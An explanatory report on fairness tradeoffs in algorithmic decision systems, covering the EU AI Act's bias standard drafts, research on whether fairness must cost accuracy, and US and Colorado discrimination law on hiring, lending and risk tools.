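DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German standards institute, says the draft's scope includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and the deployer, judged by what they specified the system to do. If the recruitment firm leaves a gap on purpose because closing it would reduce accuracy, it could argue that the gap isn't "unwanted" and so falls outside the draft's scope. The argument might fail, since "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and discrimination law applies whatever a standard contains.

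The committee took a similar approach to Article 9, which does not say who judges whether a risk is acceptable. Its draft on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This leaves the judgement to providers, at least in the first instance. Writing about how unsure a system has to be before it warns its user, Veale had argued that a standards body that leaves such matters to providers is "not really placing a standard on the market at all". The criticism also fits the risk draft. It is a little harsh on the bias draft, which requires firms to write down their tolerance beforehand and so makes it harder to adjust once the results are in.

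Only providers and the authorities will see the bias profile, not the public or job applicants. Most providers of the systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit, also assess their own compliance. The draft requires testing of a system's data and outputs but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Napolitano cites a case where real-world testing would have mattered. Global Witness, a campaign group, placed job advertisements on Facebook in France without targeting either sex. Women made up 93% of viewers of the one for preschool teachers and 6% of viewers of the one for mechanics. France's equality regulator found the delivery system discriminatory in October 2025. Meta, which had argued that its algorithms simply look for the people most likely to be interested, rejected the ruling.

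### A timetable that the standards helped to delay

The committee missed its first deadline for the standards, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply in August 2026, but in mid-2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

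The first harmonised standard under the Act appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own procedures. National bodies had rejected an earlier draft, which drew 1,288 comments. The other standards, including the one on bias, were still unfinished.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who think it demands too little have the same complaint. Until December 2027, the recruitment firm can keep selling its software without meeting the Act's high-risk rules, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

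### Three ways to write a standard

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) set out three things a standards body could do when it meets a hard question of values.

JTC 21 could decide the fairness tradeoff itself, for instance by requiring that a hiring tool's error rates differ by no more than three percentage points between women and men. Providers would then know what was required of them, but Laux and colleagues doubt that such a decision would be democratically legitimate. Standard-setting is a technical process that tends to exclude the public and other non-experts.

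A standards body could instead write down whatever consensus it finds. Laux and colleagues found that one major standards organisation had historically done this. They reject the method because a consensus can be wrong, and a standard based on one gives people a false sense of safety. Participants may also agree on very little. Davis and Schmidt think they may never agree on bias, because their interests diverge and experts haven't settled how to detect or correct bias. People who can't agree on a number can still agree that somebody should choose one and give reasons, which is roughly what the bias draft contains. Laux and colleagues predicted that basing standards on consensus would leave developers or users to define fairness.

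Their own proposal is *ethical disclosure by default*. A standard would specify the minimum tests a provider must run, the records it must keep and the results it must publish. Local stakeholders, who know the setting and have the standing to decide, would then choose the values. The aim is to limit the provider's discretion. The proposal demands more than general transparency because the standard fixes the tests, so a provider couldn't publish only the metric on which its product did well.

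The draft standard on bias requires tests and documentation but not a public report, so the choice between fairness tradeoffs stays with the provider.

### A hospital and an employer

Suppose a public hospital is buying software that decides which patients with chest pain a doctor should see first. Each year the hospital treats 100 men and 50 women who are having heart attacks. Under ethical disclosure by default, the standard might require the vendor to publish the software's results at several settings.

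| Setting | Men's heart attacks missed (of 100) | Women's heart attacks missed (of 50) | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's default | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| Lower threshold for women | 10 | 5 | 900 |
| Lower threshold for everyone | 5 | 5 | 1,500 |

The default threshold misses women's heart attacks at twice the rate of men's. A lower threshold for women makes the rates equal, but causes 80 extra false alarms for each woman whose heart attack it catches. If the hospital lowers the threshold for everyone, it misses the fewest heart attacks, but again misses women's at twice the rate of men's.

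The hospital is better placed than the vendor to choose. It can handle 1,500 false alarms a year if it has doctors to spare. Otherwise, those patients will delay the treatment of others, and only the hospital knows by how much. Its managers and doctors also have a duty to the patients on both sides of the tradeoff. But hospitals elsewhere face the same question of whether equal rates matter more than fewer missed heart attacks, and a woman could reasonably ask why her chances depend on which hospital the ambulance takes her to.

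Skill is a harder problem. A large teaching hospital may employ statisticians who can judge whether the vendor's test patients resemble its own, but a small hospital probably doesn't. A national health service could set up one team to advise all its hospitals, but most would then follow its advice, so the team would in effect be making the choice for them.

The hospital's power to refuse a product depends on the alternatives. It can reject one vendor if another's table shows better results. But if every vendor trained on mostly men's records, and every product therefore misses heart attacks more often in women than in men, disclosure will reveal the problem and the hospital will still have no better product to buy.

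The Act already assigns some of this work to buyers. From December 2027, certain deployers will have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it and send the results to the national authority, as the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and private firms that provide public services, so it would normally apply to the hospital. The assessment must list the groups likely to be affected and the risks to each, but a hospital that knows only the vendor's default setting will have little to compare that setting with.

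An employer buying the recruitment software would normally have no such duty. If the vendor published its error rates, the employer would learn that the tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable men and 23% of suitable women. It might not care, because it would still fill its vacancies and the wrongly rejected applicants would bear most of the loss. It could easily read the applications itself instead, but it has little reason to do so for the applicants' sake. Applicants have a reason to object to the software but no say in the purchase, and a works council, where there is one, represents existing employees.

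Letting local stakeholders make the choice works best when the buyer of an AI system is accountable to the people affected by its errors. For employers and lenders, the proposal relies more on its public reports. Journalists, regulators and rejected applicants could use these reports, and Napolitano argues that people need to see a choice before they can contest it.

### Faster and better informed?

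Davis and Schmidt share many of the doubts about the legitimacy of standards bodies, but they see practical advantages in leaving the detail to them. Lawmakers can keep the Act general enough to outlast any one technology, experts can fill in the requirements more quickly, and firms get definite requirements to follow. They add that it is easier to criticise this arrangement than to find a replacement for it.

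So far, the standards bodies haven't been faster than the legislature. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU published it three years and three months later. The standards bodies have had their request for more than three and a half years and have finished one harmonised standard, though the Act's final text didn't exist during the first year. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). JTC 21 may therefore still finish sooner than is usual for a standards committee.

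Some ways of speeding up standard-setting make the legitimacy problem worse. In October 2025, the technical board above JTC 21 asked it to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active. The board also allowed a standard to skip the final formal vote if national bodies had approved it at the enquiry stage, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Small groups finish sooner, but they favour organisations that could afford to take part from the start.

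The claim about knowledge is more convincing for questions of measurement than for questions of rights. The bias draft requires providers to prove that a gap is tolerable and to set the tolerance before testing. Both measurement rules improve the draft, and few legislators would have thought of them. But knowing how to measure a three-point gap doesn't help anyone decide whether women should have to accept it. The Commission seems to have doubted the committee's knowledge of rights, since in January 2025 it proposed telling CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in that field.

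The EU can settle fairness tradeoffs without relying solely on a slow parliament or a private committee. Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own *common specifications*, and it is at least answerable to the elected Parliament. EU institutions can also settle a conflict between groups themselves, as the Court of Justice did when it stopped insurers from charging men and women different prices. Lawmakers could set a maximum gap between groups for hiring tools and leave the committee to specify how firms must measure it. The recruitment firm would then know how large a gap the law allows, and a woman it wrongly rejected would know which politicians had agreed to that limit.

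## The view that most of these tradeoffs can be avoided

If the law limited the gap between women and men, the recruitment firm might be able to meet the limit without making its software worse. Some researchers think this is usually possible. They object that asking who should decide a fairness tradeoff assumes too readily that the tradeoff is real, because many apparent tradeoffs come from a badly chosen target, too short a search for models or a narrow view of how people use the software. They accept the impossibility results but think these limit practical choices much less than people suppose.

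### A clash of metrics without a clash of values

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, gives the philosophical version of this view. There is a formal tradeoff between accuracy and a fairness metric when no model a developer could build both satisfies the metric and comes close to the best achievable accuracy. Fazelpour accepts that this happens, but denies that it shows a conflict between the values behind the two measures. Inferring such a conflict requires assuming that the accuracy score measures what people care about, that the model's output alone determines the decision, and that nothing changes once the model is in use.

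A health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 shows how the assumption about accuracy can fail. The algorithm used past spending as a proxy for medical need. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one cost $10,000 to treat last year and the other, who struggled to get appointments, cost $6,000. A model that predicts both bills exactly is perfectly accurate about spending but still ranks the second patient too low. Moving that patient up makes the model less accurate about spending and more accurate about illness.

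The model may also be only one part of the decision. Suppose one model misreads 10 of 100 scans, and doctors misread the same 10, so nobody catches the errors. Another model misreads 15, but doctors catch 12 of them. If the doctors add no errors of their own, the hospital makes 10 mistakes with the more accurate model and 3 with the less accurate one. Something similar can happen with fairness, since a human decision maker's biases may offset a model's or add to them.

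A fairness measure can look better or worse when its long-term effects are considered. Fazelpour describes a lender that equalises loans between groups by lending to people who can't repay. The gap in loans closes immediately, but the defaults damage those borrowers' credit records and may leave their group worse off later.

Fazelpour's argument shows that a conflict between metrics isn't enough to establish a conflict between values. It doesn't show that values rarely conflict, and Fazelpour says the wider view often reveals new conflicts. For example, consulting more of the people affected can improve a system but also delay it.

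### Accurate about the wrong outcome

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, takes the point about targets further. No dataset records who would be a good employee, so developers often train hiring software to find applicants who resemble people the firm has already hired. If the firm used to overlook women, a correction that makes the software worse at imitating past hiring may make it better at finding good employees. Cofone argues that fairness necessarily costs accuracy only when three conditions hold together:

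- the definition of fairness doesn't itself require accuracy;
- the recorded outcome closely tracks what the decision maker wants to know;
- the recorded outcome isn't biased.

The condition about definitions rules out too many real tradeoffs. Cofone says equal error rates can't conflict with accuracy because they are a form of accuracy. But a system can equalise its error rates by making more errors, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates for Broward County showed.

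The conditions about the recorded outcome are sound but hard to check. Risk tools such as COMPAS learn from arrests, and Cofone cites some criminologists who estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black suspects as white ones, and others who estimate that they are 9% to 22% more likely. In Broward County, police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. If police caught Black reoffenders twice as often as white ones, white defendants actually reoffended about one and a half times as often as Black defendants. If police caught them only 22% more often, Black defendants still reoffended slightly more. Correcting for bias in arrests could therefore shrink the gap in base rates or reverse it. Cofone acknowledges that a fairness adjustment might correct too little or too much.

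Sometimes a better measure is available. In *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues trained models to estimate diabetes risk from a US health survey of 18,000 adults. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk for everyone, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they had less access to doctors. The survey also included a blood test for everyone. Adding those results to the training data corrected for the missed diagnoses without reducing accuracy for one group to improve it for another.

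Finding the right target still requires somebody to say what the system is for. That was easy for the health care programme, which existed to help sick people. It is harder for hiring, where managers may disagree about what makes a good employee. Fazelpour notes that organisations sometimes leave a phrase like "good applicant" vague on purpose, so that people who disagree can still work together. A developer who replaces a bad target with a better one may remove a tradeoff, but also settles that disagreement.

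### Many models with the same accuracy

Even with a fixed target, a developer usually has more than one good model to choose from, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that two equally accurate models can select people from different groups at different rates, so a developer can often train many models and keep the one with the smallest disparity.

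In some cases, switching to a fairer model leaves nobody worse off. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions, although gender influenced one while the other relied on facts such as income and tax history. A bank can switch to the second without changing any decisions. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) discusses the possible benefit of employers choosing different models that are equally good. A candidate whom one model misjudged would then have a better chance elsewhere.

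Other switches move errors from one group to another. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 65 women and 35 men, an equally accurate one wrongly rejects 50 of each, and neither makes any other errors. The firm loses nothing by switching to the second model, but 15 more suitable men are rejected. The men had no right to the earlier distribution of errors, and the change is probably fair. But equal accuracy removes only the conflict between women and the firm, not the one between women and men.

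Recent experiments suggest that such alternatives are common. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that retrained several kinds of model on small samples from several datasets and tested them on the full populations. In many cases the gap in selection rates varied much more than accuracy did, so retraining alone could find a noticeably less discriminatory model. The paper also offers a stopping rule, under which the developer ends the search when the gain from another attempt falls below a level the developer has chosen. It warns that industry models may behave differently.

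Some of the strongest evidence from real programmes is older. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings where there was too little help to go round:

| Setting | What the model had to choose | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people for mental health outreach, to keep them out of jail | Race and ethnicity |
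| San Jose, California | Which of 4,500 rental properties to inspect first | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students much older than their classmates, and the rest |
| US school fundraising site | 1,000 teachers' projects at risk of going unfunded | Richer and poorer schools |

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of places that went to people or projects that really were at risk, and fairness by whether the model found the same share of real cases in each group. In Johnson County, the original model found real cases among white people at a rate 50% higher than among others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as high as 250%. They then gave each group its own threshold, kept the number of places the same and tested the result on later data. This greatly reduced the disparities and changed accuracy by no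 more than one percentage point in any setting.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps explain this result. When a programme can help only the people at the top of the list, many people just above and just below the cutoff are in need, so swapping some for others wastes few places. They expect a larger loss where a programme reaches further down the list, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. Choosing the fairest model, as model multiplicity allows, would not have been enough in Johnson County, because every model they tried there was significantly unfair before the adjustment.

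### Upstart and the meaning of "as accurate"

Upstart, the lender from the Howard University example, uses software that considers borrowers' education to help decide who gets a loan and at what price. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. Few outsiders have had such access to a commercial lending model.

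The monitor reviewing Upstart's lending model would look for alternative models if a group's approval rate fell below 90% of the comparison group's, and the rate for Black applicants did. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the monitor found a model with a smaller disparity that Upstart could probably have used, but the company had updated its own model by then.

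Upstart and the monitor then disagreed about how accurate a fairer model had to be. Suppose Upstart's model scores 80 for accuracy but could plausibly score from 78 to 82 on new borrowers, and a fairer model scores 79. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79 is within the range Upstart already accepts for its own model. Upstart would compare the two models directly and keep its own if it was reliably one point better. Upstart's test is better at detecting a difference, while the monitor's is meant to show whether the difference matters in practice. Upstart said that its investors were highly sensitive to accuracy, and the two sides never agreed.

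In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor Relman Colfax acknowledges research questioning whether fairness has to reduce accuracy, but says of the tradeoff that "in our experience it is common." One reason is that a lender tunes its model to a particular accuracy measure, so alternatives often do worse on that measure. The tradeoff also depended on what was being predicted. Upstart's model predicts both who will default and who will repay early, and a less discriminatory alternative was almost indistinguishable from it at predicting defaults alone.

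The monitor also would not recommend a model that helped Black applicants but created a significant new gap by sex or age, or predicted risk meaningfully less well for another group. This restriction is reasonable, but it leaves fewer alternatives, and someone had to decide that a new gap for women would count against narrowing the gap for Black applicants.

### When equal numbers make treatment worse

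The diabetes study also contains evidence that fairness rules can do harm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues took 1.5% as the risk above which a patient can expect to benefit from screening. They compared a model that used age, body mass index and race with one that ignored race. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the race-blind model estimated a risk of 1.15%, too low for screening, although the real rate among such patients was close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, it estimated 1.9%, high enough for screening, although the real rate was 1.3%. Ignoring race would deny nearly 14% of all Asian patients screening they could expect to benefit from, and would screen about 9% of all white patients even though they could expect to be worse off for it.

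Equalising screening rates has similar effects. With accurate risk estimates and a single threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lower it to about 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a useful test, and some white patients would get one that did them more harm than good.

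This is evidence against popular fairness rules, but it doesn't show a conflict between Asian and white patients. Both groups do better with accurate risks and a single threshold, and because the United States could afford to screen every adult regularly, testing one group doesn't leave fewer tests for the other. There is still a conflict between more accurate screening and the possible harms of using race in medicine. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that using race may encourage the belief that races are inherently different, and may weaken trust among patients who already have reason to distrust doctors. More accurate screening doesn't settle how much weight these harms deserve.

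Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise many fairness methods for *levelling down*, which means achieving equality by making every group, or only the better-off groups, worse off. They attribute this to the use of measures that cover only the gap between groups. They find that researchers don't do the measurement or analysis needed to justify levelling down, and propose starting from the harm people suffer instead. Their criticism partly supports the view that tradeoffs are avoidable, because a developer who levels down has often passed over a design that would be better for some people and worse for none.

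### A fixed number of places

The hardest cases are those where one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose a school district has 100 tutoring places and two groups of students, each with 100 who will drop out without help. The district replaces a poor model with a better one, then moves places between the groups until the same share of at-risk students in each gets a place.

| | Old model | Better model | Better model, equal shares |
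|---|---|---|---|
| Places for group A | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Places for group B | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| At-risk students reached in A | 36 | 44 | 35 |
| At-risk students reached in B | 18 | 26 | 35 |
| At-risk students reached in total | 54 | 70 | 70 |

The better model reaches eight more at-risk students in each group, so keeping the old one would be wasteful. Moving 15 places from group A to group B then involves no tradeoff by Rodolfa and colleagues' measure of accuracy, because 70 of the 100 places still go to students who need them. But nine at-risk students in group A lose their places to nine in group B, and group A ends up slightly worse off than under the old model. Rodolfa and colleagues themselves describe their method as trading correctly identified cases in one group for those in another.

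The exchange would be less even if the district knew so little about group B that only 5 of the next 15 students were at risk. Nine students in group A who needed help would then lose it so that five in group B could get it.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which a city has $10,000 for free rides to court, and 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have court dates. People who miss their dates may go to jail. Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to get the most people to court keeps 510 white and 220 Black residents out of jail. Splitting the rides equally keeps out 355 of each. The total falls only from 730 to 710, but 155 fewer white residents and 135 more Black residents avoid jail.

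### Measuring what remains

Better engineering cannot remove a conflict of this kind while the budget and the available information stay the same. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove a version of this for yes-or-no decisions. Their proof covers every rule that uses a given set of facts about people, however the rule was produced. For a wide range of fairness scores, the best rules all apply a separate threshold to each group's true probabilities. The resulting Pareto frontier depends only on the population, the fairness score and the value of each outcome to the people involved, so a better algorithm can move a system up to the frontier but not past it.

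Their method can also show when an algorithm loses accuracy unnecessarily. Wilms and Heitz used US census data to compare threshold rules of this kind with an earlier algorithm that tried to balance accuracy against equal selection rates. The threshold rules did clearly better, and they were more accurate even when both methods ignored fairness and treated the groups alike. Part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from making the earlier algorithm fairer was therefore due to a weakness in the algorithm itself.

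A system on this frontier may still treat people badly. In one invented population, Wilms and Heitz considered a treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't. Most of the frontier consisted of rules that, in one group, gave the treatment to the people least likely to have the disease and refused it to those most likely to have it. Such a rule narrows the gap between the groups by making one of them worse off. It counts as optimal only because the frontier is based on the decision maker's benefit and the size of the gap, not on how well each group does.

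An agency that wants to know how much conflict remains should therefore measure the results for each group separately. It would first check its recorded outcome against a better measure, as the blood tests allowed for diabetes. It could then estimate the best result achievable for group B at each level of results for group A. If the current system falls short of that, a better design can help one group without hurting the other. If it already matches that best result, the agency can count how many people in one group lose for each person who gains in the other. Wilms and Heitz show that finding their frontier requires only an estimate of how risk is spread within each group, not a finished model, which makes this more practical. But their method handles one fairness score at a time, and the estimate will be wrong if the recorded outcomes are biased.

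None of these studies shows what share of the disparities in working systems would remain under such a test. Correcting the target removed an injustice in the health care case, and setting separate thresholds for each group reduced accuracy very little in Rodolfa and colleagues' programmes. The claim that most tradeoffs can be avoided is more plausible for conflicts between fairness and accuracy than for conflicts between groups. A one-point loss of accuracy measures the effect on a whole programme, not how likely a student in group A is to lose her place.

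The number of places is itself a decision. With at least 130 places instead of 100, the school district could reach 44 at-risk students in each group without taking a place from anyone in group A. The developer can calculate how many places are needed, but only the people who control the district's budget can pay for the extra 30.

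## What American law requires, forbids and leaves open

Lawmakers and judges in the United States have argued since the 1960s about whom a hiring test, a lending rule or an admissions policy may disadvantage. The resulting rules are quite specific about how an organisation may select people, but contain very little about the errors it makes in selecting them.

The two most important bans are on disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A hiring model that subtracts points from women is disparate treatment, and so is one whose designer left out sex but chose other inputs to exclude women. A model that rewards an unbroken work history, and so rejects more women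 without anyone intending it, may count as disparate impact. The person suing doesn't have to prove intent, which helps when the designers may never have thought about women.

The bans do not apply equally everywhere:

| Field | Different standards by race | Neutral model, unequal results |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Forbidden, with few exceptions | The employer must justify the practice |
| Housing | Forbidden | The landlord or seller must justify the practice |
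| Lending | Forbidden, apart from some special credit programmes | Federal regulators long asked for a justification, but have turned against the idea |
| Pretrial release | Forbidden without a compelling reason | The Constitution forbids it only if someone intended it |

American law places the fewest limits on pretrial risk scores, the field where the fairness debate began. The constitutional rule comes from *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a test for police recruits didn't violate the Constitution merely because Black applicants failed it far more often. A Black defendant in Broward County therefore had no constitutional claim just because COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white defendants. Justice Department regulations forbade unjustified disparities in courts and police forces that took federal money. But the Supreme Court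 ruled in 2001 that private people couldn't sue under rules of this kind, and the department repealed the regulations in December 2025.

### What the four-fifths guideline measures

For hiring, at least, federal agencies adopted a numerical guideline in 1978. Under this four-fifths guideline, a ratio of two groups' selection rates below 80% is generally evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose an employer uses the hypothetical tool from the start of this report to screen applicants and rejects everyone it flags. With a shared threshold, the tool rejects 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. The selection rates are 50% and 80%, so the ratio is 62.5%, well short of the guideline. With the raised threshold for group A, the tool rejects 200 people from each group and the ratio is 100%, but it misses a much larger share of the unsuitable applicants in group A than in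 group B. This doesn't affect the ratio, which depends only on how many people in each group are selected, not on whether they are suitable.

The four-fifths rule is a weak check on tools that reject few people. If a background check excludes 2% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants, the selection rates are 98% and 94%. The ratio between them is 96%, well above the rule's 80% threshold, even though Black applicants are three times as likely to be excluded.

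A ratio below 80% does not by itself make a practice unlawful. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to the work. The Supreme Court held them unlawful without finding that the company had meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the principle into the employment statute in 1991. An employer whose practice causes a disparity must now prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker wins if he identifies another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity, called a *less discriminatory alternative*, and the employer refuses to adopt it.

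Congress left open how much accuracy an employer must give up to reduce a disparity. In June 1989, the Supreme Court had said that an alternative with less disparity must be equally effective. Congress disliked the decision, but instead of writing a different standard, it told courts to apply the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the ruling. The earlier cases hadn't settled the matter either. Thirty years later, Upstart and its monitor got stuck on much the same question.

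The statute also leaves the worker to find the alternative. A rejected applicant who has never seen the model can hardly do that, and an employer nobody has challenged has no express duty to look for one.

### The most direct correction

An employer that finds a large disparity could quickly remove it by setting a separate threshold for each group, but a 1991 law bans adjusting test scores or cutoffs by race or sex in hiring. The employer can therefore be liable for the disparity, and also for using the simplest method to remove it.

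In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam for promoting firefighters to lieutenant. The pass rate was 58% for white candidates and 32% for Black candidates, so the Black rate was 54% of the white rate. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results, and firefighters who had scored well sued instead. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that the city had acted because of race, without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate impact suit.

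The majority added that an employer may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Timing matters because nobody knows at the design stage who will earn a promotion, but once the results are in, particular people have earned one and lose it if the employer then throws out the results.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that the law restricts the use of protected traits less than most people assume. Setting different thresholds for different races would usually be unlawful. But Hellman thinks a designer can sometimes lawfully use race when its only role is to help decide which other facts are informative about a person.

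Suppose that 40% of white defendants who have moved house often miss their court date, compared with 20% of other white defendants. Among Black defendants, the figure is 25% whether or not they have moved often. If all four groups are the same size, a model that doesn't use race will give every frequent mover a risk of 32.5%. A court that detains people above 30% would jail Black defendants for moving often, even though moving doesn't raise their risk. A model that uses race can give them their true risk of 25%, and the court can apply the same threshold to everyone.

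Including race in the model also leaves some defendants worse off. If the court instead detains people above 35%, it releases white frequent movers under the race-blind model but jails them under the model that includes race. The model that includes race is more accurate about them, but a white defendant could fairly say that he is in jail on facts that would have set a Black defendant free.

That defendant has a stronger case since *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended the use of race as a factor in university admissions. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." He also called admissions zero-sum, because a benefit to some applicants comes at the expense of others. On the stricter reading of the decision, any model that treats two people with the same record differently because of race is a racial classification,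 regardless of the effect on accuracy. A public body could then use such a model only for a compelling reason.

The ruling concerned universities' preference for some applicants, not a correction to a measurement, so Hellman's argument could still hold. But Hellman wrote it three years before the ruling, and a county lawyer asked today whether to buy a model that uses race as an input would probably advise against it.

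### Corrections that leave no trace

The law is much more tolerant of changes that apply one rule to everybody. Suppose an employer has room to interview 100 applicants and wants ten more of them to be women. However it does this, ten fewer men will get interviews. Lowering the passing score only for women is illegal. The employer could instead stop awarding points for an unbroken work history, or pick, from several equally accurate models, the one that selects more women.

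When an employer stops awarding points for unbroken work, anyone who has taken time off benefits, including a man who spent two years nursing his father. A lower passing score for women would not help him. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim (2022) makes the related argument that many ways of taking race into account while building a model are not disparate treatment, because the finished model gives no one a preference.

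A Virginia case supports this. Fairfax County wanted a more diverse intake at its selective science high school, so it dropped the entrance exam and guaranteed places to the top students at each middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2024.

The legal rules therefore push developers to make the choice in less visible steps. Anyone can see separate cutoffs, such as 70 for men and 66 for women. But if a developer picks one model out of 200 candidates because it has a smaller disparity, that model looks exactly like one picked at random, so the people who lose out from the choice have no evidence of it.

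Developers now have a reason not to write down why they made a fairness tradeoff. In July 2025, the Justice Department warned organisations that take federal money against "unlawful proxies", meaning neutral criteria chosen because they stand in for race or sex. On that view, a memo recording that a team removed a feature from a model in order to help women could become evidence against the firm. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against the written reasons that Bambauer and Zarsky ask for.

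### New York City's published ratios

New York City has tried to make at least the results public. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on software to screen candidates must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The summary gives an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For software that selects people, the ratio is calculated the same way as in the four-fifths guideline.

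The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 50% and keep using the tool. City officials adopted the federal measure without its 80% threshold. They therefore decided which kind of fairness to measure (selection rates, not errors) but left open how much of it to require. The published figure could still hurt an employer, since a rejected applicant can take it to a lawyer.

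For software that gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss large gaps among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The published ratio is 92%. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is 43% of men's.

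Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. A missing report may therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has interpreted the law narrowly or is breaking it. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors later re-examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

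### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*. The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system.

Even this act named no metric and no acceptable gap. By using the word "unlawful", legislators referred developers back to existing discrimination law, which does not settle how good an alternative has to be. They added a duty to look for discrimination before anyone sued. They also openly favored one side by exempting systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

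On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the language model Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general over the act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including that the act burdened free speech and denied equal protection. The federal government moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the government argues that the act "compels discrimination" because developers can escape liability for unequal results only by considering race and sex, and that its diversity exemption "authorizes discrimination".

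The charge of compulsion would be persuasive if developers could reduce a disparity only by using separate thresholds. It is weaker when they can switch to an equally accurate model or correct a bad target. Colorado's statute also allowed some differences in treatment and prohibited others, and in its other charge the federal government objected to the ones the statute allowed.

Nobody ever enforced the act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked it on April 27. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement on May 14, less than three weeks after the federal government stepped in.

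### What became of the duty

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the 2024 provisions with a law about notice. It removes the duty of reasonable care and, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, the mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes. It does not require anyone to test a system for disparities or report its error rates by group.

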